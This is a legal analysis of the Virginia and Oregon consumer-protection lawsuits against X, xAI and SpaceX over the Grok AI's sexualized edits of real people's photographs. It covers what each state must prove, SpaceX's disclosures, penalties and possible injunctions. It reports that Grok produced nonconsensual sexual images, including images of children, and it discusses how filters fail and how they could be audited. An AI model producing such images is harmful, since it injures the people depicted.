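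The warning gives the states evidence of what the parent company itself knew, because SpaceX issued it more than three months after buying xAI. SpaceX also wrote in the present tense that Grok "offer[s]" such modes, so Spicy mode was apparently still available after the January scandal and the change of owner. If the companies reassured consumers about the same feature after May without mentioning those risks, the states can contrast those reassurances with the warning.

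However, statements in a prospectus are weak admissions. US law requires a company that sells shares to describe the main risks to its business, and its lawyers have good reason to include anything that might go wrong. SpaceX also defines "we" and "our" in the registration statement to include its subsidiaries, so a sentence about "our AI products" does not establish that the parent company designed them. The companies could also argue that they disclosed the risk publicly, but few people who post photographs on X are likely to have read the prospectus.

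Much of the scrutiny was already under way in May. The Jerusalem Post had reported in April that investigations were continuing in Canada, Britain, Brazil, California and elsewhere. On 4 August, SpaceX described its legal proceedings in its first quarterly report as a public company. According to *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026), these included disputes over Grok's sexualized deepfakes and content-moderation issues in Europe and the United States.

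### The money set aside for lawsuits

SpaceX has published two figures for expected legal losses. Zeff and Dave report that the company had set aside $530 million as of December 2025, partly because of complaints about Grok's sexualized images. In August the figure was $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026).

SpaceX did not yet own xAI in December, so the December figure probably comes from accounts that SpaceX later recast to include xAI's earlier results. A company can update a year-end estimate with what it learns before it publishes the accounts, so the date does not prove that anyone expected these lawsuits in December, when the surge of images had only just begun.

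Neither figure is an estimate of what Grok's images will cost. Swift reports that the August disclosures also covered privacy litigation in California and patent disputes in Texas and elsewhere. The total fell by $176 million, or about a third, between the two reports. SpaceX might have paid some claims or decided that others would cost less, so the fall alone does not show that the Grok cases were going well.

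SpaceX said the August amount covered losses that were "probable and reasonably estimable", the two conditions under which US accounting rules require a company to record an expected loss. Such a loss can be a settlement in which the company admits nothing, so the reserve shows that SpaceX expected to pay someone, but not that it thought it had broken Virginia's or Oregon's law. A small reserve would not prove innocence, because a company need not record a loss that it expects but cannot estimate.

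The $354 million reserve is small for a company of SpaceX's size. Nusca (2026) reports second-quarter revenue of $7.8 billion, so the reserve equals about four days of revenue. This gives some support to Rayfield's concern that big companies can treat legal risk as a business expense, and it helps explain why the states would want the parent company in the case.

In October, SpaceX told investors that Virginia was considering legal action. The notice was probably in SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the quarter that ended on 30 September. It is the clearest evidence that the parent company knew about Virginia's concerns before the state sued, and from then on SpaceX could not plausibly say that the matter had stayed inside a subsidiary. But the notice came at least nine months after most of the images, so it can only support claims about the autumn of 2026.

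The disclosures are good evidence that SpaceX knew about the risks of Spicy mode by May and about a possible Virginia suit by October. The states need xAI's own records from before the purchase to show what xAI or X Corp. knew when they released the image editor in December 2025, because the disclosures are poor evidence of that.

### Musk's place in the cases

Musk is not a defendant in either case. WTKR's *Virginia files 'spicy mode’ lawsuit against Elon Musk’s businesses* (2026) correctly identifies the defendants as his businesses, and Silverman lists only the four companies as defendants in Oregon's suit.

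Musk is not a defendant, but he is central to Virginia's account. The state alleges that he led the decision to build a strategy around sexual content. A company can act only through people, so Virginia needs someone whose knowledge and decisions count as the company's, and a chief executive is the obvious choice. What Musk wrote about Grok while running xAI can also be used as evidence against xAI. Baltimore had already used his post of a Grok-made bikini picture this way.

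It is less clear that Musk's words count against SpaceX. He was running both SpaceX and xAI in January, but a post about Grok's nudity settings was most naturally a statement about xAI's product. In *Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court noted that courts generally presume that a person who holds positions at both a parent and its subsidiary is acting for the subsidiary when doing the subsidiary's business. The states would need evidence that Musk made decisions about Grok on behalf of SpaceX, such as instructions to SpaceX staff or board discussions.

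The states have to prove SpaceX's control over Grok, and Musk's control over SpaceX is not enough to prove that. Each Class B share carries ten votes, and the class holds about 87% of all votes, based on the share numbers in the October report. SpaceX told investors that Musk's shares would let him control the outcome of matters that need shareholder approval.

Unlike Virginia and Oregon, New Mexico sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026), a blog post of 1 December. The state alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children in New Mexico and that the defendants ignored warnings from staff. If New Mexico proves that these warnings reached Musk before the surge, they would be much stronger evidence of knowledge than the marketing and investor documents, and Virginia and Oregon could ask for the same records.

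If a state sued Musk personally, he could have to pay money himself, but the state would have to prove his own part in the wrongdoing. It might first face a dispute over whether its courts have authority over him. Virginia and Oregon avoid that dispute by suing only the companies. They can still seek to question Musk under oath, and an injunction against a company generally also binds officers who know about it.

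## Which consumer laws do the states say were broken, and what must each prove?

Virginia is suing the four companies under the Virginia Consumer Protection Act (VCPA), and Oregon under its Unlawful Trade Practices Act (UTPA). Both laws date from the 1970s and apply to most businesses that deal with the public. Virginia has to prove that the companies misled consumers about Grok and X. Oregon makes a similar claim, but also argues that releasing Grok without adequate safeguards was unlawful whatever the companies told people. Neither state has to prove that a particular Grok image was illegal.

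### What Virginia must prove

The VCPA section *Prohibited practices*, in the Code of Virginia, lists the banned "fraudulent acts or practices committed by a supplier in connection with a consumer transaction". The legal handbook chapter *Virginia* counts 65 of them, mostly kinds of misrepresentation. The list has no general ban on badly designed products, so Virginia has to connect Grok's design to something the companies said or hid.

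Virginia alleges that the companies misdescribed their safeguards, overstated how well they enforced them, and intentionally concealed risks, according to Popular AI.

Coverage of the suit does not give the item numbers, but Virginia probably relies on the ones it used against Meta in 2023. HackerNoon's *Virginia Attorney General Targets Meta for Consumer Protection Violations*, a reprint of the court filing in that case, names items 5, 6 and 14. Item 5 covers false claims about a service's "characteristics" or "benefits", and item 6 covers false claims about its standard or quality. Item 14 covers any other deception, "false promise, or misrepresentation".

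To win, Virginia needs to prove these elements:

1. Each defendant was a supplier, meaning a business that sells, leases or licenses things to consumers or advertises them. This should be easy for X Corp. and harder for SpaceX, which can say that only its subsidiaries offered Grok and X.
2. The conduct was connected with a consumer transaction. Virginia points to the accounts that millions of Virginians have on X.
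3. The companies misrepresented or concealed something about the product.
4. The violation was willful, if the state wants civil penalties.

The state does not have to prove fraud in the usual sense, even though the statute calls the practices "fraudulent". The Supreme Court of Virginia has ruled that the VCPA reaches "considerably beyond fraud", as Virginia Business Litigation Lawyer's *Virginia Consumer Protection Act Not Limited to Fraud* reports. Ordinary fraud requires clear and convincing evidence, but the same court held in *Ballagh v. Fauber Enterprises* (2015) that a VCPA claim needs only to be more likely true than not.

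The allegation about safeguards is probably Virginia's easiest to prove, because the state can compare what a company said Grok would refuse with what Grok did. To show that the companies overstated enforcement, Virginia needs evidence of what X and xAI did after they learned of an abusive image or a gap in a filter. Virginia alleges that they were slow to act while users openly traded prompts, which is relevant, but the companies' own moderation records would be much better evidence.

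Concealment is harder to prove. In *Lambert v. Downtown Garage* (2001), a dispute over a used car, the Supreme Court of Virginia looked for a knowing and deliberate decision not to disclose an important fact. A company that had only failed to test its product would not have made such a decision. Virginia therefore needs to show that someone at the companies knew of a serious risk and chose not to disclose it. SpaceX's warning to investors in May about spicy mode shows that the company knew of a risk at that point, but the warning was public, so it is awkward evidence of concealment.

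The VCPA also gives suppliers a defense if they prove that they had no control over the act in question, or that the violation was an honest mistake made despite reasonable procedures to prevent one. The companies might use the first ground to blame users, but users did not write X's assurances. The second ground fits their case better, though it would require them to show a court what testing and checking they had done, which Oregon says was inadequate.

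### What Oregon must prove

Popular AI reports that Oregon alleges misleading safety assurances, a failure to disclose known and significant defects when people received the product, and an unconscionable practice. Each allegation corresponds to a provision of Oregon's Unlawful Trade Practices Act (UTPA).

The provision on assurances forbids a business from representing that its services have "characteristics" or "qualities" that they lack. Oregon defines a representation to include words, conduct and the failure to disclose a fact. A reassuring page about safety could therefore count as a misrepresentation because of what it left out, even if every sentence on it was true.

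Under the provision on defects, a business must disclose "any known material defect" when it delivers goods or services. Oregon has to prove that the lack of safeguards was a defect, that it was important, and that the companies knew about it at delivery. The companies may answer that spicy mode worked as they intended and so was not defective. That argument is weaker for edits of real people's photographs, because Musk has said that Grok's nudity setting was not meant to allow nude images of real people.

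Oregon can also cite *State ex rel. Rosenblum v. Johnson & Johnson* (2015), in which the Oregon Court of Appeals let the state pursue a claim that the company sold the painkiller Motrin without disclosing a known risk that some of it was defective. By analogy, Oregon might need to prove only that the companies knew Grok was likely to make abusive images of some users, not that they knew it would make them of any particular person.

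The date of delivery may cause Oregon more trouble, because a person who opened an X account in 2015 received the service a decade before Grok could edit photographs. Oregon could argue that X delivers its service every day, or whenever it adds a major feature. Its case is simpler for people who joined X or started using Grok after the first week of January 2026, by which time the problem was public and the companies were still offering the tool.

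Oregon's most ambitious claim relies on a provision that forbids "any unconscionable tactic" in selling, renting or disposing of goods or services. Even if the companies had told every user in December that strangers could use Grok to digitally undress them, Oregon could still argue that releasing such a tool was grossly unfair, though its claims about false assurances and hidden defects would be much weaker. Oregon's theory might therefore require the companies to change Grok, whereas they could in principle satisfy Virginia's by promising less.

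However, the UTPA's examples of unconscionable tactics involve a business taking advantage of a customer it is dealing with, such as someone who cannot understand an agreement or will get no real benefit from it. Releasing software with weak filters doesn't closely resemble any of them. The list is not exhaustive, so a judge could extend it, but the companies will say that a design decision is not a "tactic".

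Oregon can find some support in a contract case, *Bagley v. Mt. Bachelor* (2014). The Oregon Supreme Court refused to enforce a ski resort's waiver of liability for its own negligence, partly because the resort could guard against the danger much better than its customers could. X users were in a similar position because they could not install a filter on Grok. But the court in *Bagley* was deciding whether to enforce an agreement that the snowboarder who sued had signed with the resort, not whether the resort had broken the UTPA.

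| Subject | Virginia | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| What the companies said | They misdescribed safeguards and overstated enforcement | They gave misleading assurances about safety |
| What they left out | They intentionally concealed risks | They did not disclose known material defects at delivery |
| Releasing Grok without adequate safeguards | Evidence for the other claims | A separate claim, as an unconscionable tactic |
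| State of mind needed for penalties | Willful | Knew or should have known that the conduct was a violation |

### The statements the states are suing over

Silverman identifies several of the assurances that Oregon calls misleading. Virginia's announcement is less specific, and coverage of its complaint mostly describes the assurances without quoting them.

| Statement | Place and date | Type of claim |
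|---|---|---|
| "Zero tolerance" of child sexual exploitation | X's policy, which X repeated in mid-January 2026 | Partly aspiration, partly a claim about enforcement |
| Users may not use the service to sexually exploit children | xAI's policies, no date reported | A rule, with an implied claim about enforcement |
| The @grok account can no longer edit real people into revealing clothing | X's Safety account, 14 January 2026 | Fact |
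| X removes high-priority content, including CSAM and nonconsensual nudity | X's Safety account, 14 January 2026 | Fact, about X's practice |
| Users' data and images would be safe | Jones's description of the companies' assurances, no place or date given | Depends on the exact words |

The difference between a fact and an aspiration matters because a court can test only factual claims against evidence. In *Lambert*, the Supreme Court of Virginia held that a misrepresentation must be one of fact, not opinion. Courts also tend to excuse vague boasting, called puffery, because sensible customers don't rely on it.

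A court could accept either side's reading of "zero tolerance." The companies can argue that it expresses how strongly they condemn abuse, and that nobody reads it as a guarantee that no abusive picture will ever appear on a network with hundreds of millions of users. The states can argue that it describes what X does when it finds such a picture, so the claim would be false if X knew about sexual images of children and left them up. The 29 sexualized images of children that researchers found still public on 15 January suggest that X did this, but don't prove it unless X knew about them.

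Baltimore makes a different and possibly stronger argument about policies like this one. It calls the companies' rules "deceptive misrepresentations" because the companies "themselves, are violating them through Grok". @grok is the companies' own account, and a user who reads the rules can reasonably assume that the companies follow them, even if they may have trouble stopping strangers from posting forbidden pictures. The argument works for CSAM and nonconsensual nudity if the rules covered them, but less well for bikini pictures that no rule clearly prohibited. Baltimore also made it under a city ordinance that covers "unfair" practices as well as deceptive ones, and no court has ruled on the argument.

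xAI's policies are harder to use. "You may not do this" is an instruction to users and can't be true or false. Oregon argues that such policies led consumers to expect protections that the services did not provide. This is more convincing if xAI also told people that it enforced the policies or had built Grok to respect them. The states will need the exact wording in force on each relevant date, since a consumer in December could only have been misled by the version on display then.

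X's 14 January statement about the @grok account is the closest to a pure statement of fact. It specified an account, a type of edit and a group of users, and it concerned software that X controlled. If @grok kept making those edits, the statement was wrong, or at best premature. X's claim that it removed high-priority content is also factual, but one overlooked image would not disprove it. The states would have to show that X regularly failed to remove such material or did not treat it as a priority.

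The assurance that Virginians' "data and images would be safe" is the closest to the harm of those Jones describes, but also the vaguest. If the complaint quotes X promising to protect users' photographs from misuse, Virginia could have a very good claim. But if Jones is only summarizing the impression X's safety pages gave, the companies will call it puffery.

The companies could also argue that nobody could have believed Grok was tightly restricted, because they advertised it as rebellious and sold a mode called "Spicy". That may persuade a judge about people who chose to use that mode. It is much less persuasive about people who never used Grok and only posted photographs on X, since they couldn't tell from the name that a stranger could use their pictures.

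### Is a free account a consumer transaction?

The companies may argue that a consumer law about transactions does not apply to X because most people use it for free. The wording of both laws favors the states on this point.

In Virginia, a consumer transaction includes the "advertisement, sale, lease, license or offering for sale" of services for personal, family or household use, according to Virginia Business Litigation Lawyer's *VCPA Applies to Consumer Transactions, Not Consumer Goods*. The definition does not mention a price. An advertisement can be enough, and X's terms give each user a free license to its software.

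The definition of services helps Virginia even more. The Code of Virginia's *Virginia Consumer Protection Act* (VCPA) defines services to include the subject of an "access contract", a contract for electronic access to another person's computer system. An X account seems to be such a contract. The legislature also told courts to apply the VCPA as "remedial legislation", which is a reason to resolve close questions in favor of consumers.

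Virginia used the same approach against Meta, whose social networks are also free. The state simply alleged that Meta was a supplier of goods or services in consumer transactions, according to HackerNoon. A court refused to grant Meta summary judgment, which would have given it a win without a trial, according to the Office of the Attorney General of Virginia's *ICYMI*. The case ended in a $353 million settlement, according to the same office's *Attorney General Jay Jones on C-SPAN Discussing Landmark $353 Million Settlement*. This is encouraging for Virginia, but the settlement did not establish that a free account counts as a consumer transaction, and the Supreme Court of Virginia does not appear to have decided the question.

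Oregon's law covers services that people "obtain" for personal, family or household purposes, and defines trade to include distributing them "by sale, rental or otherwise". That wording easily covers free services. The ban on unconscionable tactics is narrower because it applies to "selling, renting or disposing of" services, so Oregon would have to argue that giving people free access to Grok is disposing of a service.

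If a judge excluded free accounts, the states would still have smaller cases. People who bought a subscription clearly entered a consumer transaction, and starting in January, X told users to subscribe if they wanted to edit images. But many of those subscribers may have made the deepfakes themselves, and they would be much less sympathetic victims than the people whose photographs they altered.

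### People in the pictures who never used X

A person can appear in a Grok image without having an X account. A friend might have posted their photograph, or a stranger might have taken it from a school website and uploaded it to the app. It is hard to call the person pictured a consumer of Grok, because they have bought nothing, agreed to nothing and probably read none of the companies' assurances.

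This does not prevent the states from suing, because a misleading statement to X's users breaks the law even if the person pictured never saw the statement. The states could still use a photograph of a woman who has never used X to prove that the statement was false and that X deceived its users.

The difficulty is greater for Oregon's claim about unconscionable tactics, because that claim does not depend on a statement and the person most clearly harmed may not be a customer. The UTPA requires the tactic to be "in connection with" supplying a service. It does not expressly say that the victim must receive the service, but its examples all involve customers. Oregon can avoid the problem by concentrating on X users, who were customers and whose posts Grok's editor could use.

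Jones's focus on account holders is therefore a sensible legal strategy, but it leaves out some of the people with the strongest complaints, who would have to rely on their own lawsuits or on the laws about sexual images.

### Do consumers have to have relied on the statements?

The states do not have to show that Virginians or Oregonians read X's policy, believed it and lost money as a result. Proving that would be very difficult, because few people read a network's safety policies before they post a photograph. Private plaintiffs do face similar requirements. In *Owens v. DRS Automotive Fantomworks* (2014), the Supreme Court of Virginia held that a consumer suing over a misrepresentation must prove reliance and damages. In *Pearson v. Philip Morris* (2015), smokers who had bought "light" cigarettes failed to win class-action status in Oregon, largely because each would have had to show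 that the advertising caused their loss.

Those requirements come from the parts of the two laws that let individuals sue if they suffer a loss "as a result of" a violation. Attorneys general sue under different provisions, and the VCPA expressly excuses Virginia from proving damages when it asks for an injunction. Oregon's attorney general can sue to stop an unlawful practice without identifying a customer who lost money.

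Oregon has especially good case law on this point. In *State ex rel. Rosenblum v. Living Essentials* (2023), the state sued the maker of 5-hour Energy drinks over its advertising. The Oregon Supreme Court held that the state did not have to show that the misrepresentations would have affected buying decisions. So even if almost nobody chose X because of its "zero tolerance" policy, Oregon could still win on a false statement about the service's characteristics. The claim about undisclosed defects is an exception because that provision requires the defect to be "material".

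Loss could still matter when the court decides what to order. Virginia wants restitution for consumers, which is hard to award to people who paid nothing. This may be one reason Virginia alleged consumer losses against Meta, even though it did not need to show them to get an injunction.

### What counts as knowing or willful?

Silverman quotes Rayfield as saying that the companies "lied to our faces about non-existent safety measures", but Rayfield does not have to prove a lie for every claim. Under the UTPA, a violation is willful if the business knew or should have known that its conduct was a violation. In *State ex rel. Redden v. Discount Fabrics* (1980), the Oregon Supreme Court said that willfulness required only ordinary negligence about whether a statement was true. A company could therefore violate the act willfully by promising effective filters without properly testing them.

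The claim about defects requires more proof, because the defect must be "known". Oregon's evidence includes the consumer groups' warning of August 2025 and xAI's many reports of suspected child exploitation, but neither proves that the company knew how badly the December editor would perform. Knowledge is much easier to prove for the period after the flood of pictures began. Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that Musk first laughed at the pictures and praised the jump in X's user numbers.

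The VCPA has no comparable definition of "willful". A court can issue an injunction even if the violation was not deliberate, and in *Owens* the Supreme Court of Virginia said that consumers do not always have to prove intent to deceive. But penalties depend on willfulness, so Virginia's account of the motive matters there. Harrison Dupré quotes the state's allegation that the companies "intentionally released a product that inundated their platforms with CSAM". That is a very strong claim. The Center for Countering Digital Hate put sexualized images of children at about 0.5% of what Grok posted on X, and not all of those would legally be CSAM.

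It also describes the wrong kind of intention for a deception case. A company could deliberately release a risky product and still believe what it told the public about its safeguards. Virginia needs to connect the release to those statements, for instance by showing that the people who approved X's assurances knew how few restrictions Grok had.

The VCPA also presumes that a business acted willfully if it continued a practice after the attorney general told it by certified mail that the practice violated the act. The business can rebut this presumption. The January letter might not qualify, because its public summaries do not show that it identified violations of Virginia's law. Virginia may have sent a more formal notice later, because the VCPA normally requires the state to notify a business and give it a chance to respond before suing.

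Such a notice could explain how SpaceX knew to tell investors in October that Virginia was considering legal action. Oregon normally has to give notice too, but only ten days before it files, so it could have waited until November. A notice in the autumn would make it easier to prove that later violations were willful, but it would not help much with the earlier ones in December and January.

### One photograph under both laws

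Suppose a woman reads X's "zero tolerance" policy in December 2025 and then posts a family photograph from her free account. On 2 January a stranger tags @grok and asks for a sexualized image of her, and the image appears in the replies.

Virginia can identify X Corp. as the supplier and her account as the consumer transaction if she lives in Richmond and a court accepts that a free account qualifies. But the policy she read was about child sexual exploitation, and she is an adult, so the picture does not make it false. Virginia would need another assurance that covered her, such as a rule against nonconsensual nudity or a promise that her images would be safe. If the picture showed her in a bikini, even a rule about nudity might not be enough.

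If the stranger had sexualized her child, X's "zero tolerance" policy would be directly relevant. X might still answer that the policy meant it would remove the picture and suspend the user. Virginia would want to know whether anyone reported the picture and how long X left it up. Virginia could also argue, as Baltimore does, that X's own account produced what X's rules forbade.

If the woman lives in Portland, Oregon faces the same question about the policy but has other options. It could argue that X should have told her, before she posted, that anyone could have Grok alter her pictures. It would then have to show that X knew of the danger when it delivered the service to her, and the public evidence that X knew is thinnest for December. Oregon could also argue that letting strangers use Grok to alter her photographs was unconscionable, a claim that would be just as strong if she had never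 read the policy.

Suppose everything happened on 20 January instead, six days after X said that @grok could no longer make such edits for anyone. If the stranger used @grok, the picture would directly contradict that statement, whether it showed her nude or in a bikini. Both states would have a good example of a false assurance, and the companies would have to explain why the block failed. If he saved her photograph and used the standalone app, the picture might not contradict anything X had said, but Oregon could still argue that offering an app that could make such pictures was unconscionable.

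In a deception case, the same picture could therefore be good evidence or nearly useless, depending on the date and on which version of Grok the stranger used, even though the harm is the same. This makes Oregon's unconscionability claim valuable despite its legal risks.

### Why the states did not rely on laws about sexual images

Both states have criminal laws against CSAM and against distributing intimate images without consent. Those laws seem to address the harm more directly, and neither attorney general's announcement explains why the suits rely on consumer law instead. Several possible reasons are apparent from the laws themselves.

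Virginia's crime of disseminating intimate images covers fakes, but it requires malice and an intent to coerce, harass or intimidate the person shown. Oregon's version requires an intent to harass, humiliate or injure. A user who makes a fake nude of a classmate may well have such an intent. That intent is much harder to prove against a company that wanted more subscribers, even if it cared little about the people in the pictures. Virginia's statute also exempts online services from liability for content that another person provides, so the two sides would dispute whether Grok's pictures come from the user or the company.

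These laws also require proof about individual images, and nobody has gathered it for the estimated three million on X. Most of the bikini pictures would probably not be explicit enough to be covered, and the same limit narrowed Bonta's cease-and-desist letter in California. A consumer case can include milder pictures if the companies promised to prevent them.

Both states also let victims sue over intimate images, but those claims belong to the victims, not the attorney general. Consumer law lets the state bring one case on behalf of the public, ask for changes to Grok, and win on a lower standard of proof than in a criminal prosecution. It may also help the states overcome a defense under Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for what users post, because the states can argue that they are suing over the companies' own promises.

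The disadvantage is that a victory might not establish that making the pictures was wrong. A court could find that X misdescribed a filter in January without deciding whether the company is responsible for the images that got through. Suing under consumer law does not rule out criminal charges later, and local prosecutors in either state can still charge the people who asked Grok for the pictures.

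## What could the courts order, and how large could the penalties be?

If the states win, the courts could fine the companies, make them give up money and order them to change their conduct. The table shows what each state wants, according to Popular AI, The Record and Focal News' *Oregon AG Dan Rayfield Sues SpaceX Over Grok AI's Explicit Deepfakes* (2026).

| Remedy | Virginia | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
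| Injunction | Yes | Yes, permanent |
| Civil penalties | Up to $2,500 per willful violation | Up to $25,000 per willful violation |
| Disgorgement | Gains tied to violations | Gains tied to violations |
| Restitution for consumers | Yes | No report of a request |
| Legal costs | Yes | Yes |
| Jury trial | No report of a request | Yes |

Restitution returns money to the people who paid it, while disgorgement takes away the company's gains, whether or not the money goes to its customers. Claims Journal mentions damages, which is probably a looser term for restitution here.

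The $1 million minimum in Oregon's complaint is probably a formality, since Oregon courts charge higher filing fees for larger claims. The state names no total and plans to specify the penalties it wants at trial, although it named a total of $2 billion when it sued OpenAI.

A jury in Portland could decide whether the companies' statements were false, but under Oregon's statute the court sets the penalty. Judges also normally decide whether to grant injunctions. In Virginia, the penalties would go to the state's Literary Fund, which helps pay for school buildings.

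### How the count decides the total

Both caps apply to each violation, so the total depends mostly on what a court considers a violation. The numbers of violations in this table are all hypothetical.

| What counts as a violation | Number of violations | Virginia maximum | Oregon maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each false statement | 20 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Each time a consumer received a false statement | 10,000 | $25 million | $250 million |
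| Each X account in the state | 2 million in Virginia, 200,000 in Oregon | $5 billion | $5 billion |

The Virginia Attorney General's Office refers to "millions of Virginians" in its announcement, and Oregon's complaint mentions hundreds of thousands of Oregonians, according to Focal News. The account numbers are about the lowest that fit those descriptions.

The smallest totals would be negligible for SpaceX, which had set aside $354 million in August for all its probable legal losses. The largest are very unlikely, because the caps are maximums and a judge who counted every account could still set a low penalty for each. At $10 an account, the Virginia penalty in the last row would be $20 million.

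Oregon asks the court to count each misrepresentation, omission and unconscionable tactic as a separate violation, according to Popular AI. If a safety page made one false claim about Grok's filters and left out a known danger, Oregon could count two violations, plus a third for releasing the tool without adequate safeguards.

That request does not settle the more expensive question of whether a false claim read by 100,000 Oregonians is one violation or 100,000. Oregon has a decent argument for the higher number on hidden defects, because the duty to disclose them arises at delivery and each customer gets a separate delivery. The argument is weaker for a single public post, which the companies will say they published once, however many people saw it.

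Appellate courts in Virginia and Oregon do not appear to have decided how to count violations when a company misleads a large online audience. Virginia's $353 million settlement with Meta equals the maximum penalty for 141,200 violations at $2,500 each. But both sides agreed to that amount, so it is weak evidence of how a Virginia judge would count violations.

In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set a penalty of $1,250 per violation and counted violations by the number of deceptive materials the company had circulated, which came to hundreds of thousands. The appeals court removed the penalties for sales conversations because the state had not proved what the salespeople said. The decision does not bind judges in Richmond or Portland, but they could find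 its reasoning useful.

If they followed it, the states would need to know how many people in each state saw each statement. X is better placed than most companies to provide this because it counts the views of every post. Popular AI's copy of the companies' 23 November statement shows 3.64 million views. That number is worldwide and may count some people more than once, so the states would need X's internal records to work out how many Virginians or Oregonians saw the statement.

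The need to prove willfulness could also reduce the number of violations penalized. There is so little evidence of what the companies knew in December that a judge might find a statement from that month false and still impose no penalty for it.

The US Constitution limits penalties by banning excessive fines, a rule that the Supreme Court applied to the states in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019). The Court has said that a fine is excessive if it is "grossly disproportional" to the offense. A $5 billion penalty for a few misleading posts would be easy to challenge. The states could defend a large penalty more easily if they proved that the companies kept making false assurances while knowing that Grok was producing sexual images of children.

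### What an injunction could require

The injunction may matter more than the money. Both attorneys general announced that they were seeking "significant new protections", and the safeguards that Oregon calls missing are a reasonable guide to what they have in mind. An order could include several kinds of terms:

- The companies could have to stop making claims about Grok's safety that they cannot support with test results.
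- They could have to test their filters before each release and keep the results.
- An outside auditor could repeat the tests and report to the states or the court.
- Grok could have to refuse sexualized edits of real people, or let users block edits of their photographs, as the attorneys general asked in the January letter, according to the D.C. Attorney General.

A ban on unsupported claims would be the easiest order to get, because it matches the violation that both states allege. Virginia's consumer law lets a court issue injunctions to "restrain and prevent violations," and the violations Virginia alleges are deceptions. Changes to Grok itself would be much easier to get if Oregon won on its unconscionability claim. Either state could get more in a settlement, because a company can agree to terms that a judge could not impose.

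It would be hard to word an order precisely enough to enforce. An order to use "adequate safeguards" would not tell the engineers what to do, and the court would have no way to tell whether they had complied. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out a Federal Trade Commission order that told a medical laboratory to set up a "reasonably designed" data-security program, because the order was too vague to enforce.

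An order that Grok never make a nonconsensual intimate image would be clear but probably impossible to obey. Image generators can produce different images from the same request, people keep finding new ways around filters, and no filter can tell from a photograph whether the person in it consented. The companies would breach the order the first time such an image got through, however good their system was.

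A judge could avoid both problems by setting a maximum failure rate. Suppose the order allowed Grok to comply with no more than one in 1,000 abusive requests in a standard test. To be 95% confident that Grok met that limit, an auditor would need to make about 3,000 requests without a failure. The 43 prompts in Reuters' second round of tests were enough to show that Grok often failed, but they would be far too few to show that it met such a limit.

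A system that just met that standard would still produce 1,000 images if users made a million abusive requests. The test would also need new prompts each time, or the companies could tune their filters to the old ones without blocking any more abusive requests from real users.

Safeguards against child sexual abuse material (CSAM) are harder to test. Producing or possessing CSAM is a federal crime, so an auditor cannot ask Grok for it and count the results. The auditor could check whether Grok refuses such requests before it generates anything, but that would leave the filter on finished images largely untested. The companies' logs of blocked requests might help if someone independent could inspect them.

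Popular AI points out that the wording of an order would also determine how freely engineers could choose a fix. If a judge required a particular type of classifier, it might be obsolete within a year. If the order set a limit on the failure rate instead, engineers could choose their own method and the court could still check compliance. The order would also have to cover new versions of Grok, since the companies could otherwise replace the product the auditor tested.

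Violating an injunction would bring further penalties. Virginia's cap rises to $5,000 for each willful violation, while Oregon's stays at $25,000. Judges can also punish a company for contempt of court. The courts would again have to decide how to count violations. If each forbidden image broke the order, even a small failure rate could become very expensive.

### Would the order protect people elsewhere?

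A state court can give orders to any company over which it has authority, even if the company's servers are in another state. But judges in Richmond and Portland would be enforcing laws that protect consumers in Virginia and Oregon. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that a state may not punish a company to change what it lawfully does in other states. A judge would therefore probably limit the order to conduct that affects people in the judge's own state.

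The companies used a geoblock in January, so they already know how to follow different rules in different places. They could try to comply by blocking certain requests only in Virginia and Oregon.

That would protect Virginians poorly. A man in Texas could still ask Grok to alter a photograph that a woman in Richmond had posted, and her neighbors could see the result. To prevent this, the order would have to cover photographs posted by people in Virginia, wherever the request came from. X could probably enforce such a rule for pictures it can trace to a Virginia account. It would have much more trouble with a photograph that someone had saved and uploaded to the standalone app, because the file may not show where the person pictured lives.

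An order requiring truthful claims would reach further in practice. X's Safety account posts the same statement to everyone, so if the companies had to correct it for Oregonians, people in other states would see the correction too. The companies might also decide that one set of filters for the whole country is cheaper than separate filters for two states, but a court could not assume they would.

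### How would a court measure the gains?

Reports differ on which profits Oregon wants SpaceX to give up. Nanguneri says the state is asking for any profits from the tool, while Popular AI describes a request for gains tied to the violations. The second amount could be far smaller, because people used Grok for many things unrelated to sexual images.

Subscriptions are the obvious place to start, because of the January paywall. But a subscription to X also covers other features, and many people would have subscribed anyway. Suppose 50,000 Virginians each paid $8 for a month of access:

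- If the court counted everything they paid, the gain would be $400,000.
- If X would normally have had 40,000 subscribers, only the other 10,000 would count, and the gain would be $80,000.
- If a quarter of those 10,000 had subscribed for the image editor, the gain would be $20,000.

In this invented example, the choice of method changes the gain from the same month of sales by a factor of 20. The companies' records of when people subscribed and what they did next would be the best evidence for choosing among the methods. In federal securities cases, the government needs only a reasonable estimate of the gains, and the defendant then has to show which part was legitimate. If state judges borrowed that approach, missing or unclear records would hurt the companies more than the states.

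In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), another securities case, the Supreme Court generally limited disgorgement to net profits. If Grok's image tools cost more to run than they brought in, a judge who followed *Liu* might find no profits to take. The states could answer that the companies gained users, attention and advertising rather than immediate profit. That is plausible, but those gains are very hard to value, especially for people who used Grok for free.

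Some subscription revenue is also hard to tie to the alleged deception. Someone who subscribed in order to undress a classmate paid because he thought the safeguards were weak, not because X had promised strong ones. His payment is a gain from the tool's design, which fits Oregon's unconscionability claim, but it is not obviously a gain from misleading anyone. The deception claims fit better with money X made from people who stayed on the network and kept posting photographs because they believed its assurances.

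The VCPA also does not clearly allow Virginia to take profits that cannot be traced to particular customers. It provides for restitution, which means a court can restore money to an "identifiable person" from whom a company acquired it through a violation. The court has to identify those people within 180 days of a permanent injunction.

Virginia has asked for disgorgement before, in *Com v Fifth Third Complaint* from the Virginia Attorney General's Office, but there the state also relied on a federal financial law that expressly allows disgorgement. In its filing against Meta, reprinted by HackerNoon, the state asked for restitution of "monies acquired by means of any VCPA violations", which is closer to the VCPA's wording.

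Restitution could also refund subscribers who made the images. A judge could exclude anyone whose account was used to make abusive edits, but X would then have to search its records for those accounts.

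## How do SpaceX and critics of the suits answer them?

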